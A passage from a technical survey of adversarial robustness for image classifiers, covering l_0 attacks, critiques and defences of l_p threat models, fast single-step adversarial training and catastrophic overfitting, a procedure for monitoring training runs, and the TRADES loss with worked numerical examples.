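Gradients help less with l_0 attacks than with the other norms, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and an l_0 attack makes large ones. The number of changed pixels is also a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Projection is easy, since the attacker keeps the largest changes and undoes the rest. But a slight shift in the gradient can change which pixels are kept, making the search jump from one set of pixels to another.

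One remedy is to replace the count with a smoother function. Scionis and colleagues adapted an existing attack to l_0 by penalising the sum of |δ_i|^(2/3), which rises steeply near zero and so pushes small changes to exactly zero. The strongest attack in their l_0 tests was *σ-zero* (2024), which also searches by gradient. Their method for building a combined attack allocates up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, and it assigned 8,500 of them to σ-zero.

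The same jumpiness causes trouble in training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) argues that low-compute l_0 training works only with a smoothed loss. With enough computation, direct l_0 training can do well. Scionis and colleagues scored models by the area under their curve of robust accuracy against l_0 radius, as a percentage of the area obtained by picking the best model for each image. A model that Zhong and colleagues trained on l_0 attacks with the TRADES loss came first with 72%. Their version with plain PGD adversarial training scored 57%, behind Maini and colleagues' multi-norm model (65%) and Jiang and colleagues' l_1 model (63%). Training on l_1 attacks therefore looks like a decent substitute for l_0 training, but not the reverse, since both l_0-trained models scored below 1% at the standard l_1 radius.

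### Whether a small norm preserves meaning

An l_p ball is a good threat model only if it matches what the trainer cares about, usually that the image still shows the same thing. Sharif and colleagues split this into two questions.

Two images can look alike even when the l_p distance between them is large. Shifting or rotating a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel value, but the photograph looks the same to a person. In two examples that fooled a network, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed and the l_2 distance was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the standard radius. An attacker can therefore use small shifts and rotations to get around any protection that training on l_p balls provides.

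Is a small norm sufficient? To find out, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Some participants saw originals, some saw attacks meant to fool only the network, and some saw attacks of similar size meant to fool people as well. The percentages are the participants' average accuracy:

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Originals | Attack on the network | Attack on people too |
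|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l_0 result is the most damaging, because changing a few well-placed pixels turned one digit into another and people were confident in their new answers. The CIFAR-10 results are much less relevant to current practice because they use such large radii. The l_infinity radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the standard, and the l_2 radius is twelve times the standard. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller perturbations might not fool people.

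Some norms also measure the similarity of images worse than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for MNIST digits of different classes that lie close together. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels. A 7 and a 9 were 19.9 apart in l_1 and 3.21 apart in l_2. Adding 0.3 to each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which leaves the digit readable, gives an l_1 distance of 235 and an l_2 distance of 8.4. By either measure, the 7 is closer to the 9 than to a brightened copy of itself. Under l_infinity the brightened copy is closer, since it differs from the 7 by only 0.3, while the 9 differs by 0.996 in at least one pixel. This is a fair argument for l_infinity on black-and-white digits, but photographs of different objects may not contrast so sharply.

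### Models that ignore real changes

If the ball around a training image contains images with a different true label, training a model to give one answer throughout the ball teaches it to misclassify them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens in practice. They distinguish ordinary adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not people's, from invariance-based ones, which do the reverse.

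The argument assumes only that the norm sometimes ranks images by similarity differently from people. Let ε* be the distance from a picture of a 3 to the nearest picture that people would call a 5. Because the norm is imperfect, some other picture lies farther than ε* from the original and still looks like a 3. A model trained with a radius below ε* may misclassify that farther 3, and a model trained with a radius above ε* learns to call the 5 a 3, so no single radius avoids both errors.

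To build such examples, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the closest digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and an example counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images under l_0, changing about 26 pixels per image, and on 37 of 100 under l_infinity at radius 0.4. At that same radius, 88% of the hand-made examples succeeded.

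They then tested a model with a mathematical certificate that it matched the test labels on at least 87% of images under any l_infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. The certificate was correct, and the model gave the original label on 96% of the automated examples. But it agreed with what people saw in the altered images on only 63% of those examples, and on only 12% of the hand-made ones. Undefended networks agreed with people more often than any adversarially trained or otherwise hardened model in the comparison. The samples were small, but the pattern was consistent and grew stronger as the training radius increased.

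Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how a model can be this insensitive and still score well on the test set. The label z is +1 or −1. The first feature is z/2, and it defines what people see. The second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to z in the world at large, but in a cleaned-up dataset it equals z except in a small fraction α/2 of cases. A perturbation larger than 1/2 can reverse the sign of the first feature, and with it the true label. A classifier that uses only the second feature keeps its answer under perturbations of up to 0.99, so it scores as more robust than the true labels, with a robust accuracy of about 1 − α/2 on the dataset. Similarly, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 does not disturb this feature.

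Training on shifted and rotated digits as well made the models agree with people more often, though still less than an undefended network did.

This evidence is strongest against large radii. Tramèr and colleagues single out CIFAR-10 defences that aim for l_infinity robustness at 32/255, because other researchers had used perturbations of that size to turn one class into another. They also cite an ImageNet perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. The standard radii are a quarter of these sizes. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the same trade-off will appear on photographs once models become robust at larger radii. But they also found some excess insensitivity in MNIST models trained at radii below 0.1, so choosing a small radius may not remove the problem entirely.

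### The case for keeping l_p balls

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the l_p threat model. They acknowledge that critics have called it both too weak, because real attackers don't confine themselves to small balls, and too strong, because it lets the attacker set every pixel value separately. Their main answer is that l_p robustness is a minimum requirement, since a model that fails on changes nobody can see is not ready for security-critical use.

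This works only while the radius is small enough. They prove that a model's accuracy under any norm-bounded attack is at least its certified accuracy, on two conditions: images with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, and the true label stays the same throughout the ball around each image. Tramèr and colleagues' digits violate the second condition at a radius of 0.4. So the two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Robustness within a small ball is a sensible minimum, but beyond some point a larger radius is no longer an improvement.

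Mangal and colleagues also argue that no available alternative to l_p norms is both better and allows proofs. Nobody can write down a formula for "means the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but then an attacker could fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always matches human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could use that distance to find the nearest known example and copy its label.

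The simpler alternatives also have faults. Sharif and colleagues looked at structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality on which 1 means identical. A slightly rotated photograph scored only 0.36 against the original. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, while the same portrait with some random noise scored 0.87. Requiring two flawed measures to agree doesn't necessarily help, because the combination rejects any harmless change that either measure rejects.

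The other replies concern the usefulness of l_p methods, which carry over to some other threats. An attacker who rotates images, for example, chooses a rotation angle, and a trainer can put a small ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, similarly call the l_p model a crude approximation but an important stepping stone. Mangal and colleagues add that l_p-robust models often transfer better to new tasks and give predictions that are easier to interpret. These are good reasons to train such models, but they don't show that an l_p ball describes what an attacker would do.

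## Generating attacks during training at an affordable cost

Once the trainer has fixed the norm and the radius, most of the computation goes into searching the ball around every image at every update. Researchers usually measure this computation in forward-backward passes, each of which computes the loss on a batch of images and then its gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per update. FGSM training needs two, one to build the attack and one to update the weights, and training with ten-step PGD needs eleven. Training time is only roughly proportional to this count. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty methods on the same network and found that PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training.

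A backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. PGD training uses only the pixel gradient in the attack steps and only the weight gradient in the update, so using both gradients from the same pass could reduce computation.

### Reusing gradients: Free and YOPO

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients from every pass. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set it out as follows:

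1. Take a minibatch and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous one.
2. Run one forward-backward pass and keep both gradients.
3. Use the pixel gradient to move δ by a full FGSM step of size ε, and clip it to the ball. Use the weight gradient to update the network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times on the same minibatch, then move on to the next and keep δ.

The trainer divides the number of epochs by m, often 8, so the total computation matches that of ordinary training. The drawbacks are that the network sees the same images m times in a row and that each perturbation is based on slightly outdated weights. Shafahi and colleagues still needed more than ten hours to train a CIFAR-10 model.

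YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), from Zhang and colleagues in 2019, uses the fact that pixels affect the loss only through the network's first layer. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the gradient at the first layer's output multiplied by the derivative of that layer. The first factor requires a pass through the whole network, while the second takes little compute. In each round, YOPO computes the first factor once, holds it fixed, and takes n small attack steps that recompute only the second. After m rounds, it adds up the weight gradients from the m full passes and updates the weights.

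With m = 5 and n = 3, the attack takes 15 steps using five full passes and some work in the first layer, while 15-step PGD needs 16 full passes. But the frozen factor becomes less accurate as the image changes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, its derivative is constant too, so the n steps all go in the same direction and amount to one longer step.

(Trainers of very large models save in another way, by splitting training into a long cheap stage and a short expensive one.)

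### One step from a random start

Free training resists PGD even though each of its steps is a full-sized FGSM step, while plain FGSM training fails. Wong and colleagues noticed that the two methods start from different places. Free starts from the previous minibatch's perturbation, which has little to do with the new images, so they guessed that any nonzero start would do. Their method, Fast adversarial training, draws a random δ₀ with every entry between −ε and ε, and takes one step:

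δ = clip(δ₀ + α × sign(∇_x L(x + δ₀)), −ε, ε)

They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Start from previous minibatch, α = 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
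| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

PGD training is 4.6 points ahead of Wong and colleagues' method in their own table, although they describe the two as equally effective. Their short training times are also due in large part to two general techniques, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and half-precision arithmetic. In earlier reports, which used different networks, training took 785 minutes with Free and 4,966 with PGD. When both methods use the same techniques, single-step training is about six times faster than seven-step PGD.

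### Attacks from other models

Ensemble adversarial training, from the 2017 paper of that name, also uses one-step attacks but computes many of them on other networks. The trainer first prepares a few models by ordinary training and fixes their weights. For each batch, the trainer picks either a fixed model or the current one, computes a one-step attack on it, and trains the current model on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Each attack takes about as much computation as FGSM, but the other models must first be trained once.

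A network can learn to weaken one-step attacks built on itself but not those built on a fixed model, because changing its own weights doesn't change that model's gradients. Training on attacks from a fixed model helps most against attackers who can't see the network and must build their attacks on a substitute. It helps much less against a white-box attacker, who follows the current network's gradients. The same 2017 paper also tried a random step before FGSM, but Wong and colleagues found that this method, with its more restricted start and step size, did not produce models that resist full-strength PGD.

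### How catastrophic overfitting shows

The two rows with 0.00% in the table above are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step ones. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a plain FGSM training run at 8/255 in which, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had seemed nearly as strong an attack as PGD, since the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%.

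Pan (2026) repeated such a run and saved the weights every 25 batches in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. The collapse took about 75 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Someone watching only clean accuracy and the training attack would think the run was going well.

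Collapsed models can also be less accurate against smaller perturbations than against larger ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM perturbation, without changing its direction, on a model that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The loss is low at about the length of the training perturbations but high between there and the clean input, and a multi-step attack finds this high-loss region.

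### The local-linearity explanation

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the l_infinity ball if the gradient is the same everywhere in that ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

average over images and noise of cos(∇_x L(x), ∇_x L(x + η)), with each entry of η uniform between −ε and ε

Gradient alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear within the ball, and it is near 0 when the gradients at nearby points are unrelated. In the FGSM run, it fell sharply at the moment of collapse. The effect occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss highly non-linear around the images.

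This also gives a different account of why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it adds variety, because the perturbations no longer all sit at corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it simply makes them shorter. The error of a linear approximation grows with the squared l_2 length of the perturbation, and for a random start and step size α the average squared length is

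d × (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At α = 1.25ε (10/255 in the table), this gives the same length as changing every pixel value by about 7/255. At α = 2ε, where the random start failed, it gives dε², the squared length of a full FGSM perturbation.

They ran two experiments to separate the effect of shorter perturbations from that of more varied ones. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step, all with early stopping. They also forced every perturbation in ten-step PGD training onto a corner of the ball, and accuracy barely changed (50.64%, compared with 50.48%). This is good evidence that the random start works mainly by shortening the perturbation. It also explains why the random start stops helping at larger radii. In their tests, it extended the range of usable radii from 6/255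 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

Further training doesn't undo the collapse, because the single-step attack no longer produces images with a high loss. In Pan's run, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The network is then in effect training on clean images, which doesn't restore its robustness.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure into a penalty, GradAlign. The trainer minimises

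L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ × [1 − cos(∇_x L(x), ∇_x L(x + η))]

Minimising the bracketed term keeps the loss close to linear, so FGSM remains a good attack. Teymourian and colleagues use λ = 0.2 for all their datasets.

GradAlign's penalty slows training because it contains gradients, so updating the weights means differentiating through a gradient calculation. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured training times of 94 minutes for GradAlign, 33 for FGSM and 117 for PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, GradAlign took ten hours, two hours longer than PGD, the method it was meant to replace.

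ELLE, a 2024 method, enforces linearity without the second differentiation. It picks two random points in the ball and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes. ELLE needs much less computation than GradAlign but, as the benchmark results below indicate, is less dependable.

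### N-FGSM and the role of noise

N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues in 2022, goes further than the random start by drawing noise from a wider range, −2ε to 2ε, and by not clipping the result to the ball. It takes a step of size ε from the noisy image, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. It needs the same amount of computation as FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) describes such methods as making the noise part of the image instead of part of the attack.

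N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the claim that shorter perturbations are what prevent collapse. If its noise and step are roughly independent, its perturbations have an average squared length of about d × (4ε²/3 + ε²), making them about one and a half times as long as FGSM's. If length were what mattered, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than FGSM, but it avoids collapse at radii where the random start fails. Large amounts of noise therefore seem to do more than change the length.

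Teymourian and colleagues think the answer is variety after all. If every training attack has the same size, the network can learn to lower the loss at exactly that distance, and noise prevents this by varying the size. Their own method, SORA, sets the step from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The step size is

α = min(2ε, α₀ / (1 − sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁))

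where α₀ is a small constant, and α is simply 2ε if the denominator is not positive. When the loss is linear, g′ equals g, the denominator approaches zero, and the step reaches its cap. When the gradient turns between the two points, the step shrinks. SORA averages the ratio over earlier batches, so it needs no additional passes, and then draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and α.

SORA's ablation experiment supports the curvature rule much more than the random draw. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, the full method had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 45.35% without the random draw and 17.23% without the curvature rule.

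### A norm between l_2 and l_infinity

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, note that single-step training collapses under l_infinity but not under l_2, although l_2 training gives limited protection against l_infinity attacks. They looked for a middle ground by training with the best linearised step for an l_p ball with p between 2 and infinity. No fixed p worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training eventually collapsed when p was 32 or higher, and was stable but produced less robust models when p was low. On CIFAR-100, it already failed at p = 16.

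Mehouachi and Jabari choose p separately for each image, based on how concentrated its gradient g is. They measure this with (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which estimates how many pixel values carry the gradient. For g = (3, −4, 0), it is 49/25, or about 2. They found that this measure drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting begins. An FGSM step changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it points far from the gradient when only a few values matter. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is ‖g‖₁/(√d × ‖g‖₂), where d is the number of pixel values. Their method lowers p just enough to reduce this angle by a set fraction, usually 1% to 10%.

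In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.28% for plain FGSM to 46.77%, with 2% more training time. Adding noise and a penalty on changes in the output raised it to 49.62%. Training with the same noise and penalty but an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs, so the change of norm does contribute something. It is less clear how, because a lower p also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32, a perturbation spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each value by only 6.2/255 instead of 8/255. Part of the benefit may therefore be the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion described.

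### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Pan studied the weights rather than the attack. Many training runs keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's run this average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the accuracy of the current weights collapsed. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness was lost. The training loss is almost flat in that direction, so gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

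The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added this to a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs, and none of four new runs collapsed. But three of the four never needed a reset, and Pan concedes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The remaining run is the most convincing evidence, because it finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8-point threshold but at 7.94% with a 10-point threshold, when the reset came one epoch later.

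*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond to a planted pattern. On this view, the single-step perturbation acts as the pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with the local non-linearity explanation, and they describe what the network has learned more than what triggers the collapse.

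### Large radii and long schedules

Mehouachi and Jabari provide the widest comparison across radii. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 35.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 41.65% | 30.17% | 22.50% |
| Adaptive norm | 42.43% | 32.13% | 25.89% |

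The 35.77% figure is doubtful because another of their tables gives the same method 0.00% under the weaker 50-step PGD. GradAlign also survived at 16/255, with 26.24% under 50-step PGD. The adaptive norm looked far better under the same attack, at 37.16%, but AutoAttack removed most of its lead over N-FGSM. On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM fell to 0.08% under PGD, while N-FGSM reached 17.12% and the adaptive norm 19.79%.

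Several remedies prevent collapse at twice the standard radius on a short schedule, but there is much less evidence for long schedules. Mehouachi and Jabari trained for 200 epochs at 8/255 and 16/255 on both CIFAR datasets without a collapse. But when they used the benchmark's settings on CIFAR-100, training with the adaptive norm collapsed late in a 100-epoch run at 8/255, and they recommend a stronger adjustment for that setting. Pan's reset has results only for 100 epochs at 8/255.

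Moving to a new dataset can be as hard for these methods as increasing the radius. On PathMNIST at a radius of 8/255, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA had 35.54%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. No remedy has yet worked consistently across large radii, long training schedules and different datasets.

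### What the cheaper methods give up

The next table compares CIFAR-10 scores from RobustBench with those from Pan and Yao's benchmark, which trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method. Both use AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Leaderboard, robust | Leaderboard, clean | Leaderboard network | Benchmark, robust | Benchmark time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.49% | 117 min |
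| YOPO | 44.83% | 87.20% | WideResNet-34-10 | | |
| GradAlign | 43.93% | 79.84% | PreActResNet-18 | 47.99% | 94 min |
| Fast | 43.21% | 83.34% | PreActResNet-18 | 43.09% | 32 min |
| Free | 41.47% | 86.11% | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.34% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | | | | 47.77% | 32 min |

The leaderboard scores are not directly comparable because the architectures and training recipes differ, although the faster methods appear to lose almost no accuracy. WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many weights as PreActResNet-18. The PGD entry is the original model from Mądry and colleagues, and later PGD training with early stopping reached 53.42% on a larger network. The fairest comparisons are between methods on the same network. In these, YOPO scores slightly higher than PGD and Free scores lower, while GradAlign has 0.7 points more robust accuracy than Fast and 3.5 points less clean accuracy.

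When all methods use weight averaging, PGD scores higher than every single-step method in the table. Its score on CIFAR-10 is 50.49%, or 44.33% without averaging. NuAT, a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, reaches 50.10% in 49 minutes, but on CIFAR-100 it scores only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD. LIET, which is designed to keep label information out of the attack, stays close to PGD on both datasets, with 49.99% on CIFAR-10 and 26.64% on CIFAR-100. A well-chosen single-step method can therefore come within a point of PGD in less than half the time.

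These scores come from the checkpoint with the best held-out PGD accuracy, so they don't reflect any collapse after that checkpoint. Plain FGSM gets 37.28% in the benchmark, even though Pan's runs with the same settings collapsed around epoch 20.

### Monitoring a training run

Anyone who trains with single-step attacks should check for a collapse during the run. The following procedure builds on Pan's.

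1. Set aside about 1,000 training images, and keep a running average of the weights.
2. After every epoch, attack the held-out images with ten-step PGD at the full radius. Record clean and FGSM accuracy as well. For CIFAR-10 this adds roughly a tenth to the cost of FGSM training.
3. Save the weights whenever PGD accuracy reaches a new high.
4. If PGD accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best, pause the run and look at FGSM accuracy. If that has held steady or risen, the model is overfitting catastrophically. A slow decline over many epochs points to robust overfitting, which needs different treatment.
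5. Run the same PGD test on the averaged weights, after recomputing their batch-normalisation statistics. If they are still robust, go back to them. Otherwise go back to the last good checkpoint.
6. Change the attack before resuming. Shorten the step, add N-FGSM's noise or the GradAlign penalty, or take a few PGD steps. If the model collapses again, finish the run with multi-step PGD.

Resetting alone is not enough for plain FGSM. When Pan did not limit the number of resets, training reset 68 times in 100 epochs. In Pan's healthy runs, accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and in the collapsing runs it dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch, so an 8-point threshold separated the two, but it should be checked again on a new dataset. The trainer can get an earlier warning, with almost no extra computation, by tracking the cosine between the pixel gradient used for the attack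 and the gradient at the attacked image. Teymourian and colleagues saw this cosine start to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverged.

A weaker test attack can miss a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed models scored 86% under three-step PGD, and even ten steps can be too few. ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one run must have scored below 18%. Under ten-step PGD, they averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so no run can have scored below 45%. It is therefore worth running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images from time to time, and always before choosing the final checkpoint.

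## Choosing the loss and the balance between clean and robust accuracy

The loss determines what a network learns from the perturbed image that the attack has found. PGD training uses only the cross-entropy on that image. Several alternatives use separate terms for classifying correctly and for keeping the prediction the same throughout the l_p ball, and the trainer chooses how to weight them.

### Natural error and boundary error

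A network can fail on an image under attack for two reasons. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly while some allowed perturbation changes the answer. No image belongs to both groups, and together they cover every failure, because the ball includes the zero perturbation. Therefore

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of its decision boundary. The wide PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error at least 41.5%. After ordinary training, the same network's figures were 4.8% and 91.7%. PGD training therefore raised natural error by 7.9 points and lowered boundary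 error by about 50 points.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES on this split. Neither error has a useful gradient, since each image counts as simply right or wrong, so they replaced both with smooth upper bounds. Suppose there are two classes and the network outputs a score f(x) that is positive for one and negative for the other. A perturbation crosses the boundary when f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. With the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), the bound is

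robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ excess hinge loss on clean images + average of [ max over δ of φ(f(x) f(x + δ)/λ) ]

for any positive λ. "Excess" means the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. They also prove that nobody can improve the bound for all data distributions at once, but it can still be loose on a particular one. When they trained a network to separate 1s from 3s in MNIST, its robust error was about 0.6% and the bound was about twice that.

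### The TRADES loss and its weight

Let p be the class probabilities that the network gives to the clean image, and q those it gives to the attacked one. The version for many classes is

minimise over θ the average of [ −ln p_y + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p ‖ q) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. The loss adds a stability term, β × KL(p ‖ q), to the clean term, −ln p_y. Only the stability term depends on the attack, and a trainer can also compute it on unlabeled images because it doesn't use the label. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and cross-entropy for the divergence, but the usual code uses the divergence.

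The attack raises the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. It can't start at the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so it adds a tiny amount of random noise before taking ten PGD steps.

With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. As β grows, it favours networks that give the same output everywhere, which are perfectly stable and useless. Zhang and colleagues measured what happens in between, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

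| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 3 increases robust accuracy by 5.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.2, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, β hardly affects clean accuracy. The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is 6, although wider networks may need a higher value.

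### TRADES and PGD training on one image

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for truck. After an attack, it gives 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. TRADES and PGD training would choose somewhat different perturbations, but assume they found the same one.

| Term | PGD training | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output against the label | | −ln 0.70 = 0.36 |
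| Attacked output against the label | −ln 0.40 = 0.92 | |
| Attacked output against the clean output | | 6 × 0.208 = 1.25 |
| Total | 0.92 | 1.61 |

The totals are on different scales, so their changes are more informative than their sizes. PGD training pushes the probability of "cat" on the attacked input towards 1, while the stability term in TRADES only pushes it towards its value on the clean input, 0.70.

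Now suppose the network also gave the clean photograph probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and so classified both versions as a dog. The PGD loss would stay at 0.92. The TRADES loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.92, because the clean term would rise by only 0.56 while the stability term would fall to zero. In the error split, both networks make one robust error on this image, but the TRADES loss with β = 6 is lower for the network that also misclassifies the clean photograph.

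Networks compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the clean term with respect to the clean "cat" logit is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so descent on that term alone would raise the logit. With β = 6, the gradient of the stability term is 6 × 0.246 = 1.47, which outweighs it, so the update lowers the "cat" logit on a clean photograph of a cat. For this image, that happens whenever β is above about 1.2. This is one way TRADES can lose clean accuracy.

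In the original TRADES experiments, a wide residual network trained with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the model from Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack later lowered the TRADES score to 53.08%. This is nine points above the original PGD model under the same attack, but slightly below the larger PGD network trained with early stopping, so much of the advantage may have come from when training stopped.

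### Splitting the divergence

The stability term changes the clean and the attacked output at the same time, and Cui, Tian and colleagues separated the two effects in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (NeurIPS 2024). Let u be the clean logits and v the attacked ones. They showed that KL(p ‖ q) has the same gradients as the sum of two losses:

- A cross-entropy loss, −Σ p_i ln q_i with p held fixed, changes only the attacked output. It uses the clean probabilities as soft labels.
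- A weighted squared error, ¼ Σ w_ij [(u_i − u_j) − (v_i − v_j)]² over all pairs of classes, changes only the clean output. The weights are w_ij = p_i p_j, and both they and v are held fixed.

In the cat example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the clean "cat" logit is 0.14 × 1.476 + 0.07 × 0.560 = 0.246, the same as before.

Cui and colleagues then let the squared error adjust the attacked logits as well, and replaced each image's weights with less noisy averages over its class. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-28-10 scores 67.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture and also used generated images. The decomposition is exact and useful for understanding TRADES, but the gain of 0.4 points is small.

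### Why adversarial logit pairing failed

A year before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) also penalised differences between clean and attacked outputs in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added the squared distance between the two sets of logits to the loss. On ImageNet, with an l_infinity radius of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks, up from 3.9% for the same training without this term. The attacks used at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning they aimed for one chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that accept any error.

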